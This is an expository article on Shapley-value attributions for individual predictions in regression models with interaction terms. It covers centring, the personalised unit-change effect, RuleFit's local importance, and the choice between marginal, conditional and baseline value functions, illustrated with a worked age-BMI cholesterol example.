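# Shapley values for individual-level variable importance in regression with interaction terms, and their uncertainty

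## Regression with interactions and the Shapley value: the background

Linear regression predicts an outcome as a weighted sum of variables. Without interaction terms, each variable has one coefficient, which describes its effect for everyone. An interaction term is a product of two or more variables, added to the regression as another predictor. It lets the effect of one variable depend on the value of another, so no single coefficient measures how much a variable matters for a given person. The Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint result among the players who produced it, is one way to measure this. Applied to a regression, it divides each person's prediction among the variables, so age may account for much of one person's predicted cholesterol and almost none of another's. These individual shares are uncertain because the coefficients are estimates.

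### Interaction terms and centring

With two variables and their product, the prediction is

$$f(x) = \alpha + \beta_1 x_1 + \beta_2 x_2 + \beta_{12}\, x_1 x_2 .$$

Collecting the terms in $x_1$ gives a slope of $\beta_1 + \beta_{12} x_2$, which changes with $x_2$. Afshartous and Preston (2011), in *Key Results of Interaction Models With Centering*, take their example from experiments in which subjects receive a load of potassium. One would expect the amount excreted in urine to rise with the level in the blood, and more steeply in people whose kidneys work well. A positive coefficient on the product of blood potassium and kidney function expresses this, while a negative one would mean that the slope flattens as kidney function improves. The main-effect coefficient $\beta_1$, the coefficient of $x_1$ on its own, gives the slope only where $x_2$ equals zero.

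For $p$ variables with all their two-way products the model becomes

$$f(x) = \alpha + \sum_{j} \beta_j x_j + \sum_{j<k} \beta_{jk}\, x_j x_k .$$

Each of the $p$ variables can pair with $p-1$ others, which counts every pair twice, so there are $p(p-1)/2$ two-way products. Ten variables give 45 and fourteen give 91. Van de Wiel, Amestoy and Hoogland (2024), in *Linked shrinkage to improve estimation of interaction effects in regression models*, fitted such models to cholesterol and blood pressure in the Helius study, a large Amsterdam health cohort. They had 14 variables, including four indicators for ethnicity and four noise variables added as a check. They dropped the six products between ethnicity indicators, which make no sense, leaving 85 products and 99 coefficients, not counting the intercept. Each training set had 1,000 people. Including three-way products would have made the models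 much larger, since fourteen variables form 364 triples.

The main-effect coefficient of $x_1$ is its slope when $x_2$ is zero, and zero is often not a meaningful value. If $x_1$ is age and $x_2$ is body mass index (BMI), the coefficient describes the slope of age for people with a BMI of zero, which is impossible. Centring the variables, which means subtracting each one's mean, makes the coefficient the slope at the average BMI instead. Afshartous and Preston derive how centring changes the coefficients. With means $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$, the coefficient of $x_1$ changes from $\beta_1$ to $\beta_1 + \beta_{12}\mu_2$ and that of $x_2$ from $\beta_2$ to $\beta_2 + \beta_{12}\mu_1$. The intercept also changes, but the interaction coefficient and the predictions do not.

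Wurm and Reitan (2025) compared textbooks in *Mean centering is not necessary in regression analyses* and found that they contradict each other on whether centring is necessary. Some call it mandatory because a product correlates strongly with its factors when these have large means, and centring removes most of that correlation. Wurm and Reitan show that in ordinary least squares, centring does not change the interaction's coefficient, standard error or p-value. This result does not carry over to models with shrinkage, which pull the estimated coefficients towards zero to make them more stable. In these models, where a variable's zero lies affects the fit, because it determines which slope the method shrinks. Van de Wiel and colleagues, who use shrinkage, standardised their continuous variables by centring them and dividing them by their standard deviations.

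### The Shapley value

The mathematician Lloyd Shapley wanted to know what it is worth to a player to take part in a game, and Shapley (1953), in *A value for n-person games*, derived an answer for games in which players cooperate. Any set of players may form a coalition, and a function $v$ gives the worth of each coalition $S$. When player $j$ joins, the worth changes by $v(S \cup \{j\}) - v(S)$, the player's marginal contribution to that coalition. This amount generally depends on who is already in. A player with a rare skill may add a great deal to one group and nothing to a group that has the skill already. The Shapley value is a weighted average of the marginal contributions over all coalitions that $j$ could join:

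$$\phi_j = \sum_{S \not\ni j} \frac{|S|!\,(p-|S|-1)!}{p!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{j\}) - v(S)\bigr],$$

where $|S|$ is the number of players in $S$ and $p$ the number of players altogether.

The weights come from counting orderings of the players. Suppose the players enter a room one at a time, in random order, and each is credited with the change in worth on entering. A player's average credit over all $p!$ orderings is the Shapley value, and the weight of $S$ is the share of orderings in which exactly the members of $S$ come before $j$. Herren, Hahn and Alcantara (2026), in *Statistical Aspects of SHAP*, write out the case of three players. Player 1 enters first in two of the six orderings, last in two, after player 2 alone in one and after player 3 alone in one, so the four weights are 1/3, 1/3, 1/6 and 1/6. In general, each size of coalition receives the same total weight, $1/p$, which the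 coalitions of that size share equally. Shapley (1967), in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, described the value as a player's "expected marginal worth to a coalition formed at random".

When the Shapley value is applied to a regression, the players are the variables. A coalition $S$ is a set of variables whose values we treat as known for a given person, and $v(S)$ is the expected prediction given those values. This is the mean prediction when no values are known and the person's own prediction when all are known. When only some are known, we have to average over the absent variables. There is more than one defensible way to do this, and the rule we choose is the value function. The resulting $\phi_j$ is the attribution of variable $j$ for that person.

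*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) gives an example in which a sickness score is 5 if a patient has only fever or only cough, 2 with both, and 0 with neither. Written as a regression on two yes-or-no variables, the score is 5 × fever + 5 × cough − 8 × fever × cough. If an absent variable means an absent symptom, the Shapley values for a patient with both symptoms are averages over the two orders in which the symptoms can enter. The first symptom to enter adds 5 and the second subtracts 3, so each receives (5 − 3)/2 = 1, and the two values add up to the score of 2. Lundberg and Lee also asked 30 people to divide the score between the symptoms. In this and a similar test on dividing profits, the answers agreed much better with Shapley values than with two rival methods. These results suggest that the averaging is not counterintuitive, but two toy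 problems are thin evidence about what people want from an explanation in general.

### Four properties

The Shapley value is usually justified on the grounds that it is the only rule with all four of the following properties. Efficiency means that a person's attributions add up to that person's prediction minus the mean prediction. Symmetry means that two variables receive equal attributions if each would add the same amount to every coalition that contains neither of them. The null-player property means that a variable that adds nothing to any coalition receives an attribution of zero. Linearity means that if one model is the sum of two others, its attributions are the sums of theirs.

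Linearity is the least intuitive of these as a fairness requirement, but the most useful for regression. A regression is a sum of terms, so we can compute the attributions for each term separately and add them.

Sources list different properties, but all these lists lead to the same formula. Shapley needed only three axioms because his first, as stated in the Encyclopedia of Mathematics entry *Shapley value*, covers both efficiency and the null player. Lundberg and Lee use a different three, including consistency, which requires that a variable's attribution not fall if the model changes so that the variable contributes at least as much as before to every coalition. The formula is unique only for a given value function, as *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) explains in its restatement of Lundberg and Lee's theorem. Two analysts who average over absent variables in different ways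 can therefore satisfy every axiom but report different attributions for the same person.

### From games to single predictions

More than half a century passed between Shapley's paper and the use of the value to explain single predictions. Štrumbelj and Kononenko (2010), in *An Efficient Explanation of Individual Classifications using Game Theory*, developed this use for classifiers, which assign cases to categories. Existing general methods hid one input at a time and recorded how much the prediction changed. They show that this fails for the logical expression "1 OR 1". With either input hidden, the result is still certain to be 1, so both inputs appear irrelevant.

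Considering all coalitions corrects the error. When both inputs are unknown, and each is equally likely to be 0 or 1, the expression has a 3/4 chance of being true. Learning either input raises that chance to 1, and learning the second changes nothing. The input learned first is therefore credited with 1/4 and the other with zero. Averaged over the two possible orders, each input receives 1/8, and the two shares sum to the full rise from 3/4 to 1.

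Štrumbelj and Kononenko split a prediction into contributions from single inputs and from groups of inputs acting together. They divided each group's contribution equally among its members, then proved that the resulting total for each input is its Shapley value. In a model whose only groups are pairs, each variable therefore gets half of every joint contribution it is part of, which is why such models have a short exact formula.

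Lundberg and Lee introduced the name SHAP, for SHapley Additive exPlanations. They observed that six existing explanation methods all describe a prediction as a constant plus one amount for each variable. They showed that, among methods of this form, only the Shapley values meet their three conditions. They also published software, and much of the later literature on explaining predictions uses "SHAP values" and "Shapley values" interchangeably.

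### The case without interactions

Without products, the attributions need no averaging over coalitions at all. Suppose that $f(x) = \alpha + \sum_j \beta_j x_j$, and that learning one variable leaves the averages of the others alone. While variable $j$ is absent, it contributes $\beta_j$ times its mean to the expected prediction. Once it is known, it contributes $\beta_j x_j$. The difference is the same whichever variables came before, so every ordering gives the same marginal contribution and

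$$\phi_j = \beta_j\,(x_j - \bar{x}_j),$$

where $\bar{x}_j$ is the mean of variable $j$. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* lists this as a corollary and credits it to earlier work by Štrumbelj and Kononenko. The corollary gives the intercept as the constant to which the attributions add, and that is correct only for centred variables. In general the constant is the mean prediction.

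In this formula, a variable's attribution differs from its coefficient. A variable with a large coefficient has an attribution of zero for anyone whose value equals the mean, and a variable with a modest coefficient can have the largest attribution for someone whose value is far from the mean. Without interactions, the attribution depends only on the variable's coefficient, its mean and the person's value of it. With interactions, it also depends on the other variables.

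### One person or a population, a prediction or a fit

An attribution concerns one person, whereas much of the statistical work on variable importance concerns a population. Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Agarwal (2020) observe in *The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index* that most research on interactions also looks for those that matter across a whole data set. To measure importance in the population, Van de Wiel and colleagues follow the common practice of averaging $|\phi_j|$ over all persons. They take absolute values because in these models the signed attributions of a variable average to zero, however important it is. The average of the absolute values does not show who the variable matters for, or in which direction.

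An older use of the Shapley value in regression divides the model's fit among its variables. Acemoglu, Kleiber and Urban (2026), in *Variable Importance in Generalized Linear Models*, trace it to a 1980 textbook by Lindeman, Merenda and Gold. Here $v(S)$ is $R^2$, the proportion of the outcome's variance that a regression on the variables in $S$ explains. The method attracted little notice at first, probably because ten variables already require 1,024 regressions. Others then rediscovered it under names such as hierarchical partitioning and dominance analysis, and Stufken pointed out in 1992 that hierarchical partitioning amounts to the Shapley value.

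Dividing up explained variance and attributing a prediction use the same Shapley formula but have little else in common. Adding a variable never lowers $R^2$, so shares of explained variance are never negative, and there is one set of them for the whole sample. Attributions of a prediction can be positive or negative and differ from person to person. A variable can also matter by one measure and not by the other. Owen and Prieur (2016), in *On Shapley value for measuring importance of dependent inputs*, note that a variable with a coefficient of zero can receive a positive share of the variance if it correlates with one that has an effect. Suppose two standardised variables have a correlation of 0.25 and the outcome equals the first exactly. The second variable explains 0.25² = 0.0625 of the variance on its own and adds nothing once the first is in the model, so its Shapley share is half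 of 0.0625, or about 3 per cent. Its attribution under the formula for models without interactions is zero for every person.

### A worked model

A small invented model serves to check the formulas with numbers. It predicts cholesterol from age, $x_1$, and BMI, $x_2$. All three are standardised, so that zero is the average and one unit is one standard deviation. Age and BMI have a correlation of 0.25, and the fitted regression is

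$$f(x) = 0.30\,x_1 + 0\,x_2 + 0.40\,x_1 x_2 .$$

The main-effect coefficient of BMI is set to zero so that BMI acts only through its product with age. Three people cover the cases of interest. Person A is one standard deviation above average in age and one below average in BMI. Person B is one standard deviation above average in both. Person C is average in both.

| Person | Age $x_1$ | BMI $x_2$ | Prediction | Prediction minus mean |
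|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | −1 | 0.30 − 0.40 = −0.10 | −0.20 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 0.30 + 0.40 = 0.70 | 0.60 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.10 |

The mean prediction is 0.10. Age and BMI each average zero, but because they are standardised, the mean of their product is their correlation, 0.25. The interaction term therefore contributes 0.40 × 0.25 = 0.10 on average. This is why person C, who is average in every respect, has a prediction below the mean.

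The model also shows the effect of centring. Suppose that age has a mean of 50 years and a standard deviation of 10, and BMI a mean of 25 and a standard deviation of 5. In raw units, the same regression is 8.5 − 0.17 × age − 0.40 × BMI + 0.008 × age × BMI. Person B, aged 60 with a BMI of 30, still gets 8.5 − 10.2 − 12 + 14.4 = 0.70. The coefficient of age is now negative because it applies to someone with a BMI of zero.

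Without the interaction term, A and B would both have a prediction of 0.30, all of it attributed to age. With the term, their predictions differ by 0.80, even though they are the same age and BMI's own coefficient is zero. By efficiency, the attributions of age and BMI must sum to −0.20 for A, 0.60 for B and −0.10 for C.

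## Why coefficients mislead as importance scores

In the worked model, the predictions for A and B differ only because of BMI, but someone who judged importance by the main-effect coefficients, 0.30 for age and 0 for BMI, would conclude that age matters and BMI does not. Each coefficient gives a variable's effect only for people whose value of the interacting variable is zero, and the analyst chooses where zero lies.

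### One model, many coefficients

Suppose a second analyst records BMI as $z = x_2 + 3$, perhaps to avoid negative numbers. Substituting $x_2 = z - 3$ into the worked model gives

$$f = 0.30\,x_1 + 0.40\,x_1(z-3) = -0.90\,x_1 + 0.40\,x_1 z .$$

The coefficient of age has changed from +0.30 to −0.90, but every prediction is unchanged. Person A now has $z = 2$ and a prediction of −0.90 + 0.80 = −0.10. Person B has $z = 4$ and a prediction of −0.90 + 1.60 = 0.70, and C still gets 0. The value 0.30 is the slope of age at the average BMI, and −0.90 is its slope three standard deviations below the average, a BMI that hardly anyone has. Adding a constant $c$ to BMI changes the coefficient of age to 0.30 − 0.40$c$, which can be any number, including zero when $c = 0.75$.

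Afshartous and Preston use data on 33 men to regress creatinine clearance, a measure of kidney function, on blood creatinine, age and the product of the two. With raw variables, the coefficient of blood creatinine is −93.28, with a standard error of 32.59. With age centred at its mean of 56 years, the coefficient is −50.09, with a standard error of 8.15. The first coefficient estimates the slope for a man aged zero, and the second estimates the slope for a man of 56. The raw model estimates the slope at age 56 just as precisely, so centring does not improve precision.

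With shrinkage, recoding a variable before the fit can change the predictions as well as the coefficients. *The Choice of Normalization Influences Shrinkage in Regularized Regression* (2025) points out that, without centring, the choice between coding a yes-or-no variable as 0 and 1 or as −1 and 1 affects the interaction term in a penalised fit.

### What a test of a main effect tests

With centred variables, as van de Wiel and colleagues note, $\beta_j = 0$ means only that variable $j$ has no effect for a hypothetical person who is average in all the others. In the worked model, the slope of BMI is 0.40$x_1$, which is zero for C, who is of average age, and 0.40 for both A and B. A valid test of $\beta_2 = 0$ at the 5 per cent level would reject in only 5 per cent of samples, however large the samples were, although BMI changes the prediction for everyone who is not exactly of average age.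 In raw units the coefficient of BMI is −0.40, and a large enough sample would make it significant, but that test concerns the effect of BMI for people aged zero.

Afshartous and Preston object to the term "main effect" for this reason. An interaction model with continuous variables has infinitely many conditional effects, and they see no reason to call one of them the main one, so they suggest "conditional main effect" instead. They also interpret the centred coefficient as the variable's average effect across the range of the other variable. In the worked model, the average slope of age is 0.30, but the average slope of BMI is zero because positive slopes among people older than average cancel negative slopes among younger people.

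We could instead test whether $\beta_2$ and $\beta_{12}$ are both zero. This joint test gives the same result whatever the coding and is the right one for deciding whether BMI belongs in the model. A rejection implies that BMI matters for somebody, but we can't tell from it for whom or by how much.

Standardising puts coefficients on a common scale and moves zero to the sample mean, a more sensible reference point. But the slope of age still depends on BMI, and the coefficient gives that slope only at the sample's mean BMI, so it can change between samples. If the worked model held in a clinic where mean BMI was one standard deviation higher, with the same spread, standardising within that clinic would give age a coefficient of 0.70.

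Yes-or-no variables add a further difficulty, because nobody has the mean value. Afshartous and Preston would not centre them. Van de Wiel and colleagues code them as −1 and 1, which puts zero halfway between, say, women and men. Wurm and Reitan argue that centring probably makes misreading more likely. *When Is Prosocial Behavior Intuitive?* (2026) reports its interaction models both raw and centred, which at least lets readers see how much the coefficients depend on the coding.

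### The range of significance

Afshartous and Preston recommend plotting the whole range of conditional effects. For age, the plot has BMI on the horizontal axis and the slope $\beta_1 + \beta_{12}x_2$ on the vertical axis, with a confidence band around the line. The range of significance is the set of BMI values at which the band excludes zero. The idea goes back to a method that Johnson and Neyman published in 1936 for comparing groups. The width of the band follows from the variance of the estimated slope,

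$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat\beta_1) + 2x_2\,\mathrm{Cov}(\hat\beta_1,\hat\beta_{12}) + x_2^2\,\mathrm{Var}(\hat\beta_{12}).$$

The squared slope and this variance are both quadratic in $x_2$, so the boundaries of the range are the roots of a quadratic equation. *int3ract* (Krause, 2026) presents software that solves this equation exactly. For Bayesian models, the software computes the slope for every draw from the posterior distribution.

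Suppose, for illustration, that each coefficient in the worked model has a standard error of 0.10 and that their errors are uncorrelated. The slope of age is then significantly positive where BMI is above −0.25 and significantly negative where it is below −1.73. Between these values, including at Person A's BMI of −1, the sign of the slope is uncertain. BMI has an estimated main-effect coefficient of exactly zero, but its slope is significant for anyone more than 0.56 standard deviations from the average age, which is about 57 per cent of people if age is normally distributed.

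The plot does not test whether the effect varies. *A Practical Guide to Estimating Conditional Marginal Effects* (Liu, Liu and Xu, 2025) shows that the slopes at two values of the other variable differ by the interaction coefficient times the distance between those values, so testing whether the effect varies means testing that coefficient. In the kidney data, the interaction coefficient is not significant (0.77, standard error 0.49), yet the slope of blood creatinine is significant over nearly the whole range of ages.

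The usual band is valid at a single point chosen in advance. Reading it along its whole length produces too many false positives because it amounts to running many tests. Liu and colleagues therefore also compute a wider band that covers the entire line at the stated rate. They apply it to an experiment on how angry a threat of electoral defeat makes people, depending on the strength of their partisan identity, which is measured from 0 to 1. The effect is significant above an identity strength of about 0.2 with the usual band and about 0.25 with the wider one. The correction matters little there, but it could matter more where the effect is weaker.

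Liu and colleagues also warn that a regression produces a slope even where there are almost no data. In Krause's demonstration, one variable has a significant effect when a second variable is between −1.979 and 1.371, but the smallest observed value of the second variable is −1.632, so the lower boundary is an extrapolation. Krause's software marks it as such and draws a histogram of the data under the plot.

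The main limitation for models with many interactions is dimension. With two interacting variables, the range of significance becomes a region in a plane, which Krause draws as a heat map. The cholesterol model of van de Wiel and colleagues has thirteen, too many to draw the region. One can still plot $\beta_j + \beta_{jk}x_k$ against a single variable $x_k$, but this sets the other twelve to zero, so the plot again describes the fictive average person.

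### The personalised unit-change effect

Van de Wiel and colleagues describe an alternative that uses all of a person's values at once. For person $i$ and variable $j$, the personalised unit-change effect is

$$E_{ij} = \beta_j + \sum_{k \ne j} \beta_{jk}\,x_{ik}.$$

This is the change in the person's prediction when variable $j$ rises by one unit and everything else stays the same. In the worked model it is 0.30 + 0.40$x_2$ for age and 0.40$x_1$ for BMI.

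| Person | One more unit of age | One more unit of BMI |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.30 − 0.40 = −0.10 | 0.40 |
| B | 0.30 + 0.40 = 0.70 | 0.40 |
| C | 0.30 | 0 |

Moving the zero of a variable does not change these effects. With BMI recorded as $z$, the effect of age is −0.90 + 0.40$z$, which is still −0.10 for A, 0.70 for B and 0.30 for C. Changing the units can change them, because measuring age in decades instead of years makes each effect ten times as large.

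$E_{ij}$ is a weighted sum of coefficients, so its uncertainty is easy to calculate. With the standard errors assumed above, the 95 per cent intervals for age run from −0.38 to 0.18 for A, from 0.42 to 0.98 for B and from 0.10 to 0.50 for C. Van de Wiel and colleagues plotted the effect of age on cholesterol for 100 people who were not in the training data. The effect differed between women and men, and also among people of the same sex because of the other interactions, and a single coefficient for age would have hidden both differences.

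### Sensitivity and contribution

$E_{ij}$ does not depend on the person's own value of variable $j$. Two people with the same BMI, one aged 30 and one aged 80, have the same unit-change effect of age. $E_{ij}$ measures sensitivity, or how much one more unit would change the prediction. Importance often means contribution, or how much the person's present value adds compared with an average value. The difference is clearest for person C. One more unit of age would raise C's prediction by 0.30, but C's age is average, so it cannot be what sets C apart from other people.

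Sensitivity is the relevant quantity for working out how the prediction would change if BMI fell. Drawing conclusions about the person's health from it requires further assumptions. Liu and colleagues require, among other things, that exposure to the treatment be as good as random after accounting for the measured covariates. Contribution is the relevant quantity for explaining why a prediction is high or low. *shapr* (2025), a paper on software for Shapley values, describes an attribution in roughly this way, as the rise or fall in the prediction caused by knowing the variable's value.

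Multiplying $E_{ij}$ by the person's distance from the mean gives the change in the prediction when we replace one variable by its average and keep the others as they are. Using these changes as contributions counts the interaction term twice, once for each variable. For B, they are 0.70 for age and 0.40 for BMI, which sum to 1.10, but B's prediction is only 0.70 above that of C, who is average in both. For A, they are −0.10 and −0.40, which sum to −0.50, but A's prediction is only 0.10 below C's. A sound measure of contribution has to divide the interaction term between the two variables, as the Shapley value does.

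### RuleFit's local importance

Dividing shared terms is not enough if the measure also drops their signs. RuleFit, a method that Friedman and Popescu (2008) introduced in *Predictive Learning via Rule Ensembles*, is a regression on the original variables plus a set of yes-or-no rules taken from decision trees, such as "age over 50 and BMI over 30". Fokkema (2017) later provided an R package for models of this kind. The importance of variable $j$ for a person with values $x$ is

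$$J_j(x) = |b_j|\,|x_j - \bar{x}_j| + \sum_{k:\, j \in \text{rule } k} \frac{|a_k|\,|r_k(x) - \bar{r}_k|}{m_k},$$

where $b_j$ and $a_k$ are coefficients, $r_k(x)$ is 1 if the person satisfies rule $k$ and 0 otherwise, bars denote means, and $m_k$ is the number of variables in the rule. Each summand is the absolute change in the prediction when we drop a term and adjust the intercept, with the variables in a rule sharing its change equally.

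We can apply the same method to the product in the worked model, which has a mean of 0.25. For A, age receives 0.30 from its own term and half of 0.40 × 1.25 from the product, for a total of 0.55. For B, it receives 0.30 plus half of 0.40 × 0.75, for a total of 0.45. By this measure, age matters more for A than for B. If we keep the signs, the totals are 0.30 − 0.25 = 0.05 for A and 0.30 + 0.15 = 0.45 for B. A's low BMI cancels most of age's own contribution, and taking absolute values counts this cancellation as extra importance.

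*Hypothesis-free discovery from epidemiological data by automatic detection and local inference* (Spadaccini, Fokkema and van de Wiel, 2025) gives a similar example in RuleFit. The model contains $x_1$, a standard normal variable, and a rule that adds 1 when $x_1$ is below −1, which dampens the effect of very low values. At $x_1 = -2$, the linear term contributes −2 and the rule about +0.84, so the net contribution is −1.16, but RuleFit's measure is 2.84.

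The equal split can mislead too. Spadaccini and colleagues add a rule that requires $x_2 < 3$ and $x_3 \ge 0$. A standard normal $x_2$ is almost always below 3, so the rule effectively depends on $x_3$ alone, yet $x_2$ receives half of the rule's importance. For products, splitting whole terms also brings back the recoding problem. With BMI recorded as $z$, the recipe gives age an importance of 1.25 for A instead of 0.55, although the model is the same. Shapley values avoid this problem because they depend only on the predictions and on how we average over absent variables.

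Friedman and Popescu designed their measure to rank variables, and its weaknesses are more serious when we use it to test whether a variable matters. The measure cannot be negative, so zero, which would mean "no effect", is its lowest possible value. For example, a noise variable's coefficient might have a posterior distribution centred on zero with a standard deviation of 0.10. For a person one unit above the variable's mean, the 95 per cent interval for the signed contribution runs from −0.20 to 0.20 and includes zero, but the interval for its absolute value runs from 0.003 to 0.22 and excludes zero. Spadaccini and colleagues conclude that noise would almost always appear significant if we relied on such intervals, and their own method, RuleSHAP, uses Shapley values instead.

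## Deciding what it means for a variable to be absent

A regression needs a value for every variable to make a prediction. To measure what person A's age adds while A's BMI is still unknown, we have to substitute something for the BMI, and the fitted model does not determine what to use. The value function is the rule that specifies the substitute, and *Local Additive Feature Attribution* describes it as often the most consequential modelling choice in Shapley-based attribution.

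### Three value functions

Let $x_S$ be the person's values of the variables in coalition $S$, and let $X_{-S}$ be the other variables, which vary from person to person. Fumagalli, Muschalik and colleagues (2025), in *Unifying Feature-Based Explanations with Functional ANOVA and Cooperative Game Theory*, define three value functions:

$$v_{\text{base}}(S) = f(x_S, b_{-S}), \qquad v_{\text{marg}}(S) = \mathbb{E}\,[f(x_S, X_{-S})], \qquad v_{\text{cond}}(S) = \mathbb{E}\,[f(X) \mid X_S = x_S].$$

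The baseline version sets each absent variable to its value at one fixed reference point $b$. The marginal version averages over the absent variables' values in the background data, usually the sample used to fit the model, whatever the known values are. If we know only A's age, it combines that age with the BMI of each person in the sample in turn. The conditional version averages only over people who share the known values, so it combines A's age with the BMIs of people of that age. Many papers call the marginal version interventional and the conditional one observational.

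Fumagalli and colleagues prove that some versions agree under certain conditions. For a linear model without interaction terms, the marginal version equals the baseline version with the reference point at the mean. If the variables are independent, the marginal and conditional versions agree for any model. If, in addition, the model is linear in each variable separately, all three agree. The worked model is linear in this sense, so its three sets of attributions differ only because age and BMI are correlated (0.25).

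### Person A under each rule

The conditional version needs the distribution of each variable given the other. If age and BMI are jointly Gaussian, people of age $x_1$ have an average BMI of 0.25$x_1$, and people with BMI $x_2$ have an average age of 0.25$x_2$. People of A's age therefore have an average BMI of 0.25, and people with A's BMI have an average age of −0.25. This gives the following coalition values for A.

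| Known | Marginal | Conditional | Baseline at the mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0 |
| Age | 0.30 | 0.30 + 0.40 × 0.25 = 0.40 | 0.30 |
| BMI | 0 | −0.075 + 0.10 = 0.025 | 0 |
| Both | −0.10 | −0.10 | −0.10 |

Each attribution is the average of a variable's contributions over the two orders in which the variables can enter. In the marginal column, age adds 0.30 − 0.10 = 0.20 if it enters first and −0.10 − 0 = −0.10 if it enters second, so its attribution is 0.05. The other attributions follow the same way.

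| Value function | Age | BMI | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal | (0.20 − 0.10)/2 = 0.05 | (−0.10 − 0.40)/2 = −0.25 | −0.20 |
| Conditional | (0.30 − 0.125)/2 = 0.0875 | (−0.075 − 0.50)/2 = −0.2875 | −0.20 |
| Baseline at the mean | (0.30 − 0.10)/2 = 0.10 | (0 − 0.40)/2 = −0.20 | −0.10 |

The sums differ because the versions use different predictions as their starting point when both variables are absent. The marginal and conditional versions use the mean prediction, 0.10, while the baseline version uses the prediction for the mean person, 0. The difference of 0.10 is the average contribution of the interaction term. Person C, who is the mean person, gets zero for both variables under the baseline version. Under the other two, C gets −0.05 for each variable because C's prediction is 0.10 below the mean prediction.

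For A, the marginal and conditional attributions differ by 0.0375, entirely because of age's own term, 0.30$x_1$. People with low BMI tend to be younger than average, so learning A's BMI first lowers the expected value of that term by 0.075, and BMI gets half of this. The interaction term contributes −0.25 to each variable under both versions, although it would not split identically for someone whose age and BMI were unequal distances from the average.

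A gap of 0.0375 is small, but it grows with the correlation. If the correlation were 0.6 and the coefficients stayed the same, A's age would get −0.02 under the marginal version and 0.07 under the conditional one, so whether A's age raises or lowers the prediction would depend on the version used.

The baseline version is just as sensitive to its reference point. If we compare A with someone of average age who is as lean as A, BMI gets zero and age gets −0.10 instead of +0.10. This dependence is reasonable if we want to compare A with a particular patient or a clinical target, but harder to defend if the reference point is only a software default.

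Herren and colleagues show that averaging the baseline attributions over many reference points gives the marginal attributions. We can check this with sixteen reference people. Five are one standard deviation above average in both age and BMI, five are one below in both, three are one above in age and one below in BMI, and three are the reverse. Both variables average zero, and their correlation is (10 − 6)/16 = 0.25. The attribution to A's age is zero when A is compared with the eight people of the same age, −0.20 with the five who are younger and lean, and 0.60 with the three who are younger and heavy. The mean is (−1.00 + 1.80)/16 = 0.05, as in the table, so a small marginal attribution can be an average of larger baseline attributions with opposite signs.

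### Credit for a variable the model ignores

The dispute over marginal and conditional expectations goes back to Lundberg and Lee's original SHAP paper, which defined the value function as a conditional expectation but approximated it with the marginal one by assuming that the variables were independent. Aas, Jullum and Løland (2021), in *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent*, tried to improve the approximation by estimating the conditional distributions. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, responded to an early version of that work by arguing that the marginal expectation was itself the right quantity.

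Their main example has two yes-or-no variables that are always equal, each equal to 1 with probability 1/2, and a model that uses only the first, $f(x) = x_1$. When both are 1, the prediction is 1/2 above its mean. The marginal version gives the whole 1/2 to the first variable, while the conditional version gives 1/4 to each, because learning the second variable reveals the first. This also happens in the worked model if we delete the interaction term, since the conditional version still gives A's BMI −0.0375 even though BMI no longer appears in the model.

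BMI can have a nonzero Shapley value for A even if the regression has no coefficient for it. This does not violate the null-player property, which concerns the value function rather than the model. The value function here is the conditional expectation of the prediction, and learning A's BMI changes it, so BMI is not a null player.

Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, demonstrate the effect on survey data from 25,535 people. They fitted a linear model to predict five-year mortality from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference, but not BMI. The marginal version gave BMI no importance, while the conditional version gave it some and gave the other variables less than they received when BMI was left out of the explanation. They suggest using this to detect bias, because a model can depend on a sensitive variable through its correlates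 even if the analyst has excluded it. They acknowledge that a simple correlation analysis could also find such proxies.

*Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) calls this the indirect influence debate. Some researchers want an explanation to include influence through correlated variables, and others find it paradoxical to credit a variable that has no effect on the output. The marginal version is more practical for deciding whether a variable matters in a regression, because if all of the variable's coefficients are zero, its attribution is zero for everyone, which provides a clear null hypothesis to test. Under the conditional version, a variable can have a nonzero attribution even when all its coefficients are zero.

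### People who do not exist

The main objection to the marginal version is that it evaluates the model for people who could not exist. Aas and colleagues explain a model of mortgage default with 28 variables, including the highest and lowest balances on a customer's checking account over a year. The marginal version combines one customer's highest balance with another's lowest, so the lowest can exceed the highest. Many of the combinations they plot are far outside the range of the training data. For one of the two customers they present, the two versions gave opposite signs to a variable that measures how much the credit account balance fluctuated. The *shapr* paper argues that a model's output for such combinations has little practical relevance.

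How much this matters depends on the model. Aas and colleagues used boosted decision trees, whose predictions can be erratic where there are no data. A regression with two-way products is more predictable. In the cholesterol model described earlier, which has four ethnicity indicators, the marginal version can produce someone who belongs to two ethnic groups. But the model contains no product of two ethnicity indicators, so none of its terms depends on that impossible combination. The risk is greater when the model includes a product of two variables whose values rarely occur together, because the marginal version then relies on the product form holding where there are few data to check it.

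A subtler objection is that the marginal version depends on how we write the model. Suppose age and BMI were perfectly correlated. The regressions 0.30$x_1$ and 0.30$x_2$ would predict the same for everyone, but the marginal version would give all the credit to age in the first and to BMI in the second. The conditional version would give half to each in both. Enouen and Liu (2025), in *INSTASHAP*, make the general point that baseline and marginal attributions overemphasise the model's algebraic structure at the expense of the statistical structure. With a strong but imperfect correlation, the data barely distinguish between the two regressions, so the coefficients and the marginal attributions are very uncertain, which an interval would at least show.

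### The cost of conditioning

The conditional version avoids these problems but requires distributions that we seldom know. With 14 variables, there are 16,382 coalitions besides the empty and full ones, each with its own conditional distribution. *A Comparative Study of Methods for Estimating Conditional Shapley Values* (2023) cites an argument that only the conditional version is consistent with the standard axioms of probability, but notes that computing it is generally not straightforward.

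The obvious estimate, an average over people in the sample with the same known values, fails with continuous variables. If nobody else has exactly A's age or exactly A's BMI, knowing either one leaves only A in the average. Each coalition value except the empty one is then A's own prediction, and the two variables share the total of −0.20 equally. The split would be equal for any model, so the attributions would not show which variable mattered. *The many Shapley values for model explanation* (2019) warns that the conditional version is highly sensitive to sparse data.

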